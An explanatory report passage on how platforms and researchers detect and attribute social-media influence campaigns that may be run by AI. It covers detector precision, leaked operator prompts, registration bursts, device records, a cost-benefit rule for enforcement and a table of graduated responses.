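Some researchers accept missing some AI text in order to make fewer false accusations. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) used a detector with a precision of 0.87 to 0.97 in validation, so between 3 and 13 of every 100 texts it flagged were written by humans. *TRACE-Bot* uses the average, spread and extremes of an account's text scores, which might help with accounts run partly by a person and partly by a model.

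Operators occasionally publish part of a prompt by accident. *Generative propaganda* reports such leaks in stories from DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed campaign. Leaked prompts are much stronger evidence of AI use than a detector's score, but the DC Weekly leaks also revealed the operator's preferences about topics and framing, so a person was still directing the work. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines leaked instructions in another AI-driven campaign and tries to identify the model behind it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that human editing of AI-written messages may also help distinguish an AI-assisted campaign from a more autonomous one.

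### Records that outsiders can't see

The classifiers in the Reddit study consistently missed three of the Russian accounts, which mostly replied to other people and posted nothing that looked like propaganda. Schneider and colleagues suggest that Reddit either labelled these accounts wrongly or identified them from data that platforms hold, such as internet addresses or device identifiers.

Registration times can be useful even before an account has posted. *Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis* found that bursts of new accounts can reveal suspicious ones without data on behaviour or location. In a group that an analyst has already found, a small cluster of registrations can be informative. If 50 people joined at random times over three years, the chance that at least two of them registered in the same clock hour would be only about 5%.

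Real people can join a platform at around the same time, because a news event can bring in thousands in an afternoon. Operators can also buy older accounts, as IntelEye did. If two operators buy from the same seller, registration records may connect campaigns that have nothing else in common. Shared internet addresses are ambiguous too, since everyone in a university library may appear to use the same one.

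Device and registration records can show that one person or organisation controls many accounts, which is strong evidence of deception if those accounts pose as strangers. They don't show that a model chooses the posts, because an employee could run all the accounts from one computer.

The most direct evidence of AI control is a log of the instructions given to a model and the actions it took that matches what the accounts did. A model provider such as OpenAI may have one, but an operator who runs a downloaded model on private computers leaves no log with a provider. Investigators would then need the operator's own files or testimony from someone involved.

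### Which actions the evidence can support

The evidence a platform needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a campaign, *b* the benefit of acting against a campaign account and *h* the harm of acting against an innocent one. Acting does more good than harm on average if

p × b > (1 − p) × h

At a precision of 8%, acting on flagged accounts does more good than harm only if the harm to an innocent user is less than about a tenth of the benefit of acting on a correctly flagged account. A private review may meet that condition, but removal almost certainly doesn't. At a precision of 90%, the harm can be up to nine times the benefit.

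Real platforms can't measure these quantities exactly, but the same reasoning suggests a scale of responses.

| Action | Evidence that could justify it | Does it require proof of AI control? |
|---|---|---|
| Further review | A suspicious group or an unusual text score | No |
| Temporarily reduced reach | A suspicious group and independent evidence, such as linked registrations | No |
| Removal | Evidence for each account that it belongs to a deceptive network | No, unless the rule concerns AI accounts |
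| Public attribution | Evidence of who directed or paid for the campaign | Only if the statement says that AI ran it |

When a graph is the only evidence, the safest response is review. Schneider and colleagues also recommend sending uncertain cases to analysts instead of enforcing rules automatically. Reducing an account's reach is easier to reverse than removing it, but users may not notice and so may never appeal. A time limit and a notice to the user would reduce the harm of a mistake. Twitter has had a policy of reducing reach, and said that its ranking decisions considered whether one person had signed up for several accounts simultaneously.

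Proving AI control is difficult, but platforms can remove accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour whether people or models wrote the posts. The difficulty matters more to a journalist or government that wants to call a network an AI operation, and to a platform that requires AI accounts to be labelled.

Public attribution needs evidence that even a platform may not have, because those who commission campaigns often hire private companies to run them. The Weizenbaum Institute notes that researchers found coordinated link sharing in support of the German far-right party AfD but could not verify who was behind it. The institute proposes inferring a sponsor's resources and motives from the campaign's scale, the sophistication of its content and its efforts at disguise. Such inferences can narrow a list of suspects, but cheaper AI-written content means that an elaborate campaign no longer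 implies a wealthy sponsor.
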